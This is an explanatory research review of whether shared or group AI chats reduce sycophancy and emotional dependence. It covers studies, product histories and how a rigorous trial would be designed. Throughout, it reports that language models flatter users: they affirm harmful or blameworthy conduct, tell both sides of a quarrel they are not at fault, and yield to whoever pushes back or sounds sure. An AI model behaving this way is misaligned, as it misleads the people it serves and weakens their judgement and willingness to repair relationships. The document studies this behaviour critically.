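# Does using AI in groups reduce sycophancy and dependency?

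## The claim that AI is safer in company

Most people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot alone. Several companies have also offered versions that a group can share, and some present sharing as healthier for users. The argument is that when an assistant is used privately, its answers only have to please one person. In a shared conversation, friends or colleagues may notice when the assistant flatters someone, object to bad advice, and remain the people that person turns to for comfort.

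Some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. Microsoft, announcing shared chats for its Copilot assistant in October 2025, wrote that AI "should be social, not isolating". In *Chatbots That Build Community* (2025), Sharon Zhou of the chipmaker AMD similarly hoped that AI would move beyond one-to-one relationships and connect people with each other. The start-up Shapes went furthest. In *AI Enters the Group Chat* (Shapes.inc, 2026), it promoted its app as a fix for "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that build up in conversations with a chatbot. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that when Claude works in a shared channel, everyone can see it and "steer it in the right direction". Wu was talking about collaborating on work, though the statement is easily taken for a claim about safety.

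The worry behind the claim has some basis. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 real conversations in which people had come to treat chatbots as confidants, therapists or partners, too often with troubling results. Nineteen conversations cannot show how common such spirals are, or whether another person reading along would have stopped one.

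### Flattery, dependence and who is in the conversation

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives an example. A user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply never states that the user was right, and its neutral, rather academic language makes the approval hard to spot.

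Researchers measure different behaviors as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false statements, endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for a user's politics, and failure to question how a user had framed a problem. The choice of measure can greatly affect the results. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point to two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

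People are emotionally dependent on an AI when they need it for comfort or company so much that they are distressed without it or it displaces other people in their lives. An example is someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, panics when the service is down and has stopped phoning a sister. Heavy use alone is not emotional dependence, so the definition excludes a programmer who uses an assistant eight hours a day but forgets about it at weekends.

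One-on-one use is a private conversation between one person and an AI assistant, such as when a man asks Claude about a row with his brother. In group mode, which some writers call multi-party deployment, two or more people can read and write in the same conversation with an assistant. For example, both brothers might plan their mother's birthday in a chat where each can question the assistant and see every answer. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* makes the same distinction using the video game terms "single player" and "multiplayer".

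Pasting a chatbot's answer into a family chat does not count as using AI in a group, because the rest of the family cannot reply to the chatbot or see what it was asked. In Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025), David Petrou, founder of the group-chat company Continua, described this habit among friends planning something, who each consult ChatGPT privately and come back with what it told them, "almost like dueling ChatGPT responses".

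### What happens when one person asks alone

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives the fullest picture of what happens when people use AI alone, which is the baseline for any claim that company makes it safer. The researchers first gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, more than 11,000 prompts of the kind people bring to an adviser. Among each model's answers that took a position either way, they measured the share that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or meant to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

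Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On a separate set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

The people in this comparison were mostly strangers answering online, so it is limited evidence about group chats. Unlike an anonymous forum reader, a friend has something to lose by calling someone selfish, and may well be kinder than the people behind the 49% figure.

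Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how such answers affect the people who receive them. For all three, they preregistered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the blamed party in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with an AI model whose replies either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

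One conversation shifted people's judgement. In the live chat, participants with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the disapproving model, and they were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where participants' sense of being right rose by 43% and 62% and their willingness to take those steps fell by 21% and 28%. The live figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use, since those participants were discussing quarrels they had actually had. What people wrote to the other party also differed, with 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologising or admitting fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those the AI had backed.

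Participants rated the model that had this effect on them 9 to 15% higher for answer quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more (depending on the measure and the experiment), and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to remove a trait that brings customers back.

The study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Each effect is therefore the difference between support and open disapproval, and part of it may come from the disapproval rather than the support. The study also took place in a single sitting, so it doesn't show how long the change in judgement lasts.

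The models in that study belong to the GPT-4o generation, but newer models are still sycophantic. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the consumer apps and the APIs that developers and most researchers use. They gave each model 1,000 of the Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and had GPT-4o check every reply for validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the poster's framing. They also gave each model another 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, to see whether it would tell both parties they were not at fault.

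| Model | Sycophantic responses in the consumer app | Through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These rates pool all four measures and include some ordinary tact, such as softened criticism, which Klem and Peters concede is not always a fault. The difference between the columns is more useful because it shows that the same model flatters more or less depending on the product it is used in. The instructions that companies add to their apps may explain this, but the study could not isolate the cause. Group mode is another product with its own instructions, so neither column gives its rate of sycophancy.

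### The products, from launch to retirement

On 23 October 2025 Microsoft launched Copilot Groups, initially in the United States. The feature let up to 32 people join one conversation through a link, and Copilot could summarise the thread, propose options, tally votes and split up tasks. In a signed announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, then in charge of Copilot, contrasted this approach with that of companies that "optimize fully for 1:1 engagement" and promised new ways to measure how well AI supports a group conversation.

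The same announcement promised, in its section on personalisation, that Copilot would be supportive without being sycophantic and would sometimes push back. That promise was about how Copilot behaves with an individual user. Microsoft claimed that Groups would connect people, but it did not argue that the presence of other people would reduce flattery.

OpenAI followed on 13 November 2025 with a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, citing positive early feedback, it began extending the feature to logged-in users worldwide. A person could invite up to 20 others, but group size was not the only difference from a private chat. According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI had trained the assistant to follow the flow of the conversation and decide when to answer and when to stay quiet. OpenAI also kept each member's personal ChatGPT memory, the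 facts the assistant stores about a user, out of the group.

OpenAI promoted the feature for weekend trips, garden designs, restaurant choices and shared outlines. It came closest to a claim about judgement when it suggested that ChatGPT could settle a friendly debate as "an impartial referee", which casts the assistant as a check on the friends. The claim that AI is safer in company instead treats the friends as a check on the assistant. Axios noted at the time that most users still preferred to talk to AI one-on-one, and that many felt awkward talking to a bot in front of others.

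Neither product lasted a year. From 9 July 2026, users could no longer create or join ChatGPT group chats, and existing ones were to become read-only. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains that the company wanted a simpler product and hoped to make ChatGPT more collaborative in some other way. Microsoft began removing its feature account by account on 18 August 2026 and did not carry over the group threads. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* cites a focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions".

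Copilot's management had changed in between. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) reports that Jacob Andreou took over Copilot in March 2026, that Suleyman moved to a narrower role in model development, and that Microsoft was merging its consumer and workplace apps. The retirements are therefore weak evidence about safety in either direction. Neither company reported that groups had helped or caused harm.

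Group mode has lasted better at work. On 23 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's wind-down began, Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta to its business customers, who use it inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. One Claude serves a whole channel. Anyone there can give it a task, watch its work or pick up where a colleague left off, and administrators can see a log of who asked for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents these features as teamwork and makes no claim about flattery or attachment. In late August Anthropic was still promoting the product with examples from its own staff, who used it for data analysis, support tickets and finding bugs.

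No company appears to have published results on sycophancy or emotional dependence in group mode. Microsoft mentions "learnings" from Group Chat and OpenAI refers to what it learned from its pilot, but neither gives any figures. The measurements that Microsoft promised at launch have not appeared. Anyone judging the claim has to combine findings from research that mostly was not about these products. Claude Tag is unlikely to produce evidence on emotional dependence, because most people who give it support tickets in front of their colleagues are not looking for comfort.

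### Three claims in one

The claim that AI is safer in company combines three predictions, any of which could hold while the others fail: the model flatters less when several people are present, people resist flattery and bad advice better even if the model's answers are the same, and people grow less attached to the assistant. Suppose a shared assistant praises a reckless business plan as warmly as a private assistant would, but a blunt colleague talks the planner out of it. The colleague has helped the planner resist bad advice, although the model is just as sycophantic. If the planner then spends the evening with a private chatbot, attachment has not changed either.

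One good argument supports the prediction about the model. When Klem and Peters presented the two sides of a conflict in separate conversations, DeepSeek's app told both parties that they were not at fault in 43% of cases. If both parties were in the same chat, they could see the contradiction, so a sycophantic model would have to answer differently. But this argument applies only when the group is divided. If four friends all think that an absent fifth behaved badly, the model can flatter all four by agreeing with them.

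In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic and disapproving models as equally objective, which suggests that a person alone often cannot tell when an assistant is being too agreeable. Knowing that an AI had written the reply did not help. An onlooker with no stake in the user's quarrel might see what the user misses and bring up the other party's point of view, which the sycophantic replies tended to leave out.

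In the experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. The flattering text swayed them just as much, and they trusted its supposed human author more than they trusted an AI. A friend who agrees with the assistant could therefore make the problem worse, and a group can protect people only if someone in it is willing to disagree.

Attachment is the hardest of the three to judge from this evidence. The *Science* paper has "dependence" in its title, but Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people said they were to return with similar questions after one session. That doesn't show that people would be distressed at losing an assistant or would drop their friends. Testing for those effects would take trials that follow people's chatbot use and loneliness over weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports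 a finding closer to attachment, because it concerns how other people begin to compare with AI.

Group mode might work against that by keeping other people present when someone gets help, but it doesn't remove the private assistant. ChatGPT's group chats existed alongside each member's private conversations, and Anthropic lets Claude Tag users exchange direct messages with Claude privately. Someone already attached to an assistant can therefore join group chats and still use it in private as much as before.

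## What to measure and what comparison is needed

A trial of group mode has to test the three predictions separately, because a single "safety" score would not show which of them came true. Researchers studying one-on-one use have already developed measures for each, and most need only small changes to work in a group.

### Flattery

The simplest test of flattery is the one Cheng and colleagues ran on posts whose authors Reddit readers had blamed. The 51% it produced is what they call an action endorsement rate:

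*affirmation rate = replies that affirm the user's conduct ÷ replies that either affirm or reject it*

To adapt the test to group mode, researchers could give a model the same post twice, once from a lone user and once in a chat where other people also write. They would score each reply only on how it treats the person readers had blamed.

The formula excludes neutral replies, which could make it misleading in groups, where a model may stay neutral more often. Suppose a private assistant responds to 100 posts, affirming 50 users, rejecting 40 and staying neutral on 10. Its affirmation rate is 56% (50 of 90). If the same assistant in a group affirms 20, rejects 10 and stays neutral on 70, its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30), even though it affirms 30 fewer users. A fair report would give all three counts.

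A yes-or-no count also misses partial flattery, such as telling a boss that a doomed deal "might" still close. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how far a model's expressed confidence in a factual claim follows the user's. They had other language models estimate, from the wording alone, how likely the user and the reply each made the claim sound. They then fitted this line for each claim:

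*log-odds of the reply = a + b × log-odds of the user's message*

Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. The score is 100 times the average *b*, so zero means the user's opinion makes no difference. Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. At a score of 28, a user who sounds 90% sure instead of undecided would move a reply from 50% to about 65%. Every model deferred more when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19. A group trial should therefore include tasks as well as questions.

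Botas and colleagues screened out messages containing new evidence, because new evidence should change a model's answer. This screening matters more in a group. If a friend writes "you'd promised her you would be there", the model's reply may be less flattering because of that new fact rather than the friend's presence. One version of the test should have the friend offer only an opinion.

Language models do much of the scoring in this research. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the studies they reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* had measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies. A trial should have people rate at least a sample of replies, without telling them which came from a group.

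### Following wrong advice

Resistance to bad advice is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, used two rates:

*over-reliance = wrong AI answers that people follow ÷ all wrong AI answers*

*under-reliance = right AI answers that people reject ÷ all right AI answers*

Both measures are necessary, because a group that rejected everything the AI suggested would have no over-reliance but would still decide badly. Accuracy cannot replace them, because people can become more accurate simply by following the AI more often, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. People working alone follow 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and get 58% of decisions right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Groups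 follow 90%, just as blindly, and get 66% right. The groups are more accurate, but their over-reliance is 90%, compared with 70% for people working alone.

Someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have held that view before seeing its advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that account for this by collecting an answer before the advice. One is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer. The other, for numerical estimates, is how far people move towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. However, asking first may make people cling to their original answer.

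These measures suit a quiz better than a long chat about whether to leave a job, where no answer is clearly right and the AI's influence is spread over many turns. For such advice, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking what happened to the person, days or weeks later if necessary.

### Changed minds

For opinions, the usual method is to ask people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with British adults and compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

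*effect of the conversation = average agreement afterwards − average agreement in the control group*

The control group is needed because people can change their answers when they see the same question twice. A trial about harm also needs claims that are known to be false, or quarrels in which outside judges have blamed the participant, because a ten-point shift towards a true claim is learning. For a quarrel, researchers can ask participants how right they think they were and whether they would apologise, as Cheng and colleagues did.

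### Attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks. A trial of group mode could reuse its four questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Questions | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), "craving" part, reworded for chatbots | 5 | Whether losing the chatbot would be unbearable, and whether the person always needs it available |
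| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | 11 | Constant thoughts about the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, hiding use from family or friends |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) | 8 | Lacking companionship, feeling left out, having no one to turn to |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | 6 | How many relatives and friends the person has heard from in the past week, can confide in and could ask for help |

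The ADS-9 questions cover the distress side of emotional dependence, and the Lubben scale can show whether a person is losing contact with other people. The PCUS instead measures compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

Another option is the LLM-D12, which has six questions about depending on AI for tasks and six about depending on it for a relationship. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), the relationship questions cover seeing the AI as a companion and wanting less contact with people. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports that two separate scores fitted the answers better than a single total. Separate scores are especially important in a workplace trial, because an employee who cannot draft a report without Claude may have no emotional attachment to it.

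The claim that "group mode reduces AI dependence" is unclear unless "dependence" is defined. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used the word for addiction, for relying on AI to think, and for emotional bonds.

The questionnaires may also miss a real improvement. The review *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* calls for more evidence that such scales detect change. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, average emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had little room to fall. A trial of whether using AI in a group reduces attachment to it should recruit people who already turn to a chatbot for comfort.

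### Isolating the effect of company

To isolate the effect of using AI with other people, researchers would randomly assign participants to use it alone or in a group, and give everyone the same model, instructions, memory settings and tasks. Comparing ChatGPT's private and group chats would not have isolated this effect, because OpenAI had also changed when the assistant spoke and what it remembered. A company could still use such a comparison to learn whether its group product works better than its private one, but not how much of the difference was due to the other people.

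Even this clean comparison mixes the model's behaviour with people's response to it. Researchers can test the model separately by running scripted conversations without participants. They can test people's response by showing identical AI replies to individuals and to groups. But fixed replies probably understate the AI's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found a live conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, so a full trial needs live chat as well.

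Surveying people who already use group chats and comparing them with people who use AI privately would be much cheaper, but the two kinds of user may differ from the start. People who start a group chat have a group to invite, and they may be planning a holiday, while someone alone at midnight may be asking about a divorce. The group users could therefore score lower on loneliness and dependence even if the group chat had no effect. In the study by Fang and colleagues, initial loneliness strongly predicted loneliness four weeks later, so any difference between the two kinds of user before they opened the app would probably persist. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers measured.

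Even with random assignment, a study needs groups without AI to answer one remaining question. The table below gives invented figures for the share of people who still think they were in the right after talking over a quarrel in which they were at fault.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| In a group | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

In this example, talking to friends makes people humbler, lowering the figure by ten points whether or not an AI is present, and the AI raises it by fifteen points either way. A trial with only the two AI arms would show 55% in groups and 65% alone, which could wrongly suggest that friends protect people from the assistant's effect. Someone choosing between a private and a shared assistant should still prefer the shared one, but using no assistant would work better than either.

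Strangers recruited online are easy to assign at random, but they have no shared history or friendship to protect. A trial closer to the companies' claim would recruit groups of three friends and randomly assign each group either to share the assistant or to have its members use it separately.

Participants then have to stay in the arm to which they were randomly assigned. In a study of predictions of reoffending, Chiang and colleagues moved anyone who had waited more than five minutes for a group into the solo arm, so assignment was no longer fully random. *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends analysing people in their original arm even if they switch.

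### How many people a trial needs

A trial of groups also needs more participants. People who talk to each other end up giving similar answers, so three members of one chat provide less information than three people who never met. The figures below are illustrative.

Say that 50% of people follow a piece of wrong AI advice when alone, and researchers want to detect a fall to 40% in groups. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number in each arm:

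*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385*

That is enough for the solo arm. For the group arm, researchers multiply by the design effect, which depends on the group size *m* and the intraclass correlation (ICC). DeLong, in *Intraclass Correlation*, describes the ICC as a measure of how similar outcomes are within a cluster, compared with those in other clusters. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. For groups of three and an ICC of 0.2:

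*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4*

The group arm then needs 385 × 1.4, or about 540 people in 180 groups. Researchers who treated those 540 people as independent would overstate their evidence and report too many false positives.

The ICC of 0.2 is a guess. NIH gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range in public health and medicine, where a cluster may be a whole school or clinic. Three people in one conversation could easily be more alike than people in clusters that large. If each group must agree on a single answer, the ICC is 1, and the group arm needs 385 groups, or 1,155 people. If the participants are sets of friends, both arms need the larger numbers, because friends resemble each other before they open the chat.

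Adding the two arms without AI raises the required sample again. Detecting a ten-point difference between the AI's effect on individuals and its effect on groups requires roughly twice as many people per arm, or about 3,700 across all four arms. That is feasible for a single session, since Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 participants in their three experiments. A trial lasting weeks is harder because people drop out. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981, and in a group trial, each dropout also changes the group for its remaining members.

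### Safer conversations and total harm

Even if group conversations prove safer, offering them could increase total harm if people have them in addition to private conversations rather than instead of them. Suppose there are initially 100 private conversations that each cause one unit of harm, and that a group conversation causes 40% less in total across everyone in it.

If 10 of the 100 move into groups, total harm is 90 + 10 × 0.6 = 96, a fall of 4%. If people keep all 100 private conversations and add 10 in groups, the total is 100 + 10 × 0.6 = 106, a rise of 6%. In between, the outcome depends on *f*, the fraction of group conversations that replace a private one:

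*change in total harm = 10% × (0.6 − f)*

With these figures, offering groups helps only if more than 60% of group conversations replace private ones. This also depends on the conversations that move being as risky as the rest. If people move conversations that carry a quarter of the average harm, such as restaurant bookings, the best case shrinks from 4% to 1%. A trial should therefore record private use throughout, including use of other companies' assistants.

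### Results that look better than they are

Lower use does not necessarily mean lower dependence. People may open a shared assistant less often because they have to wait for each other, while someone who uses a private one for only ten minutes a day may depend on it heavily. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were more dependent, but they did not assign people to heavy or light use, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. Differences in time spent also did not reliably indicate differences in dependence between versions of the chatbot. People using voice spent longer with it each day than people using text, but they scored lower on emotional dependence for the same amount of time.

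Answers given in front of the group can also be misleading. A man may tell his friends he will apologise while privately believing he did nothing wrong. Researchers should collect each person's ratings separately, after the group has finished, and not show them to the other members. This is especially important for the PCUS, which includes a question about whether people have hidden their chatbot use from family, friends or therapists.

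A short trial can make group mode look better than it is. A new group chat may be busy for a week and silent by the second month, and attachment may take longer to form than the trial lasts. Fang and colleagues warn that even their four-week study may have missed longer-term effects. Changes of mind also fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Researchers therefore need a follow-up to learn whether friends' influence lasts longer than the AI's, because a single session can show only whether friends weaken the AI's influence that day.

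## How a model behaves when several people address it

The claim first predicts that a model will flatter less when several people are in the conversation. A search found no study that varied the number of people in a chat and measured how much the model flattered them. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) is related, but it examines sycophancy among AI models that debate each other, where a model may drop a correct answer to match the rest. The other evidence is also indirect, and comes from people who ask a model questions alone, simulated office teams, and AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf.

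### Two flatmates ask separately

Suppose Mia and Jonas share a flat, and Jonas's girlfriend Lea has been staying five nights a week. Mia has changed the wifi password to keep Lea off the network. In a private chat, Mia asks an assistant whether she was wrong. She writes that Lea pays nothing, but leaves out that she herself had agreed to the stay. In a separate private chat, Jonas asks whether he is wrong to withhold his share of the internet bill in return. He writes that Mia had agreed to the stay, but leaves out that Lea promised £40 a month and has missed two payments.

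Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured how often a model tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. They had GPT-4o retell 1,591 Reddit conflicts, in which readers had judged the poster not at fault, from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then gave a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models judged both parties not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and the small Llama 3 8B in 68%.

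Newer models still do this. Klem and Peters found that the ChatGPT-5.3 app cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often than the same model did through its programming interface. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite pattern, clearing both sides 82% of the time through the interface and about half as often in the app.

Flattery does not explain all of this. A model that accepts whatever it reads would also clear both flatmates, because each of them left out the damaging fact. One of the ELEPHANT experiments suggests that this uncritical acceptance matters a good deal. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the person asking no longer appeared to be a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's did not fall at all. If flattery were the main cause, the rates should have fallen further.

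### The same flatmates ask together

Now Mia and Jonas put the question to one assistant in a shared chat. The model is likely to have both missing facts, the agreement and the unpaid £80, when it replies, because each flatmate has a reason to mention what the other omitted. It also has two people to please instead of one, and a reply that calls Mia blameless will annoy Jonas.

Jonas can see when the model flatters Mia and object. That may help Mia, but it does not by itself restrain the model, which has no reputation in the flat to lose. His presence changes the model's reply only through what he writes, or if the model was trained to answer groups differently.

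A private chat can reproduce some of the benefit. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, it challenged users' assumptions more often. On posts where readers had blamed the poster, GPT-4o without this instruction accepted the poster's framing 34 percentage points more often than human commenters did. With the instruction, the gap fell to 16 points. But if Jonas isn't in the chat, the model can't include the fact that Mia agreed to the stay in its version of his side.

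The model could also flatter just as much in the shared chat, but direct the flattery at someone else. The flatmates could check for each possibility by rerunning the conversation with one change.

| Whom the reply might favour | What would give it away |
|---|---|
| The last speaker | The verdict flips when Mia and Jonas write in the opposite order |
| The most assertive | The verdict flips when Mia writes "he owes the money" instead of "I think he might owe something" |
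| The most senior | The verdict flips when the chat identifies Jonas as the leaseholder |
| The majority | The verdict flips when Lea joins and backs Jonas without adding a fact |
| The whole group | Both flatmates hear that they have a point, and the £80 never comes up |

Research on single users gives some idea of how likely the first two are. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one another model's argument for a different answer. The argument came either as the user's next message or in a side-by-side comparison, where the model saw its own answer and the rival one and had to pick the better. Seven of the eight models switched more often when the argument came as a follow-up message. Across all eight, the average switch rate was 56% after a follow-up and 44% in the side-by-side comparison.

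For Mia and Jonas, then, the timing of the assistant's reply could matter as much as the number of people. If it answers Mia before Jonas has written anything, his objection arrives as a follow-up, and the model may give way to him as it would to a single user who pushed back. If it waits until both have written, the task is closer to the side-by-side comparison, where the models were also more accurate because they were better at switching only when their first answer had been wrong.

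Stating what the answer "should be", with no reasons, worked even better than arguing for it. Such messages succeeded 84.5% of the time and overturned three quarters of the answers that had been correct. The models were from 2025, and quiz questions are very different from a dispute about wifi.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and varied only how sure the user sounded. Writing "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered it by 7 points, and by much more in some recent models, including 32 points in Claude Fable 5. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement to 20 points above its level for the plain question.

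So sounding sure does not always make a model more likely to agree. On these averages, a hesitant Jonas would get far more agreement than a Mia who seeks confirmation, but slightly less than a Mia who announces her decision. Both studies tested one user at a time, so neither shows what a model does when a firm message and a hesitant one conflict in the same chat.

### One user role for everybody

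A model may also lose track of which flatmate said what, because its training data rarely involve more than one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this through the usual stages of training.

Developers first train the model on example conversations in which every message has one of a few roles. "System" messages contain the developer's instructions, "user" messages are what the person wrote, and "assistant" messages are the replies. The model learns to predict each word of the assistant's reply from everything that came before it. Every example has one user and one reply that counts as correct.

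Next, raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score them. Training adjusts its scores *r* to fit this rule:

*probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B = σ(r(A) − r(B))*

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises as A's score increases relative to the other reply's. Developers then tune the chat model to produce replies with high scores. Each reply gets a single score, which cannot show that the reply delighted Mia and was unfair to Jonas.

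The comparisons lean towards flattery. Cheng and colleagues examined advice questions in three public collections of such comparisons and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or views, against 33% of the rejected ones. Nobody on the other side of the quarrel rated the replies. The gap is small, but it would push a model towards pleasing whoever is asking.

When a second person joins a chat, the software usually puts everyone's words into one user message, labeled by name, rather than adding a second user role. The model might receive "Mia: I changed the password. Jonas: She had agreed to the visits." This is the same format as a transcript pasted in by one person. The model has to use the names to work out who each "I" refers to, which requests conflict and whom to answer. If it makes a mistake, it may attribute one person's promise to another, or treat the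 latest request as what the whole group wants.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking the speaker: "Mia says", a name followed by a colon, and tags around each person's words. In their test of access to confidential information, which one they used made little difference. They suggest giving each person a separate role in the message format, but none of the interfaces they tested allowed this.

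OpenAI did not explain in its launch announcement how ChatGPT formatted group messages, but it did treat each reply as a response to one person for some purposes. It said that the choice of model depended partly on that person's subscription, and that the reply counted towards their usage limit. Two flatmates with different subscriptions could therefore have received answers from different models in the same chat, and those models may have differed in how much they flattered users.

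### What it means to serve several people

Economists call the person on whose behalf an agent acts the principal. A private assistant has one principal, and a shared one has several, who may want incompatible things. Yang and colleagues write the shared assistant's task as follows:

*choose the action a that maximises Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)*

*Uᵢ* is how well the action serves person *i*, given that person's private information *Cᵢ* and level of authority *pᵢ*. The weight *wᵢ* is how much person *i* counts, and someone outside the model has to set it. *F* is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information *C_share* and a policy *Π*, such as a rule about who may see the salary file.

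This formula allows flattery. Suppose a flatmate gets 1 unit of satisfaction from hearing "you're right", −1 from "you're wrong" and 0.4 from "you both have a point". With equal weights, siding with either flatmate scores 0 and the diplomatic reply scores 0.8, regardless of what happened to the £80. If Jonas has a weight of 3 because he is the leaseholder, siding with him scores 3 − 1 = 2, which beats the diplomatic reply's 1.6. A model that maximises satisfaction will therefore please the group or the member with the most weight. For the formula to favour an honest answer, *Uᵢ* would have to measure what is good for people rather than what they like to hear.

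Yang and colleagues avoid that difficulty by testing tasks with explicit rules. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts models through three kinds of simulated office problem:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Between 2 and 10 colleagues with different levels of authority make requests, some of them incompatible. The model has to pick the requests that should stand and then carry them out.
- **Confidential information.** The model guards something like a salary database. It has to serve the people on an authorised list and refuse everyone else, including those who plead urgency or claim a false permission.
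- **Scheduling.** The model has to find a meeting time that suits every required participant. In half the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

The study tested 26 models. The scores below are out of 100. The first column combines two errors: accepting requests that the model should have refused and refusing requests that it should have accepted.

| Model | Picking the right requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Scheduling | Average |
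|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
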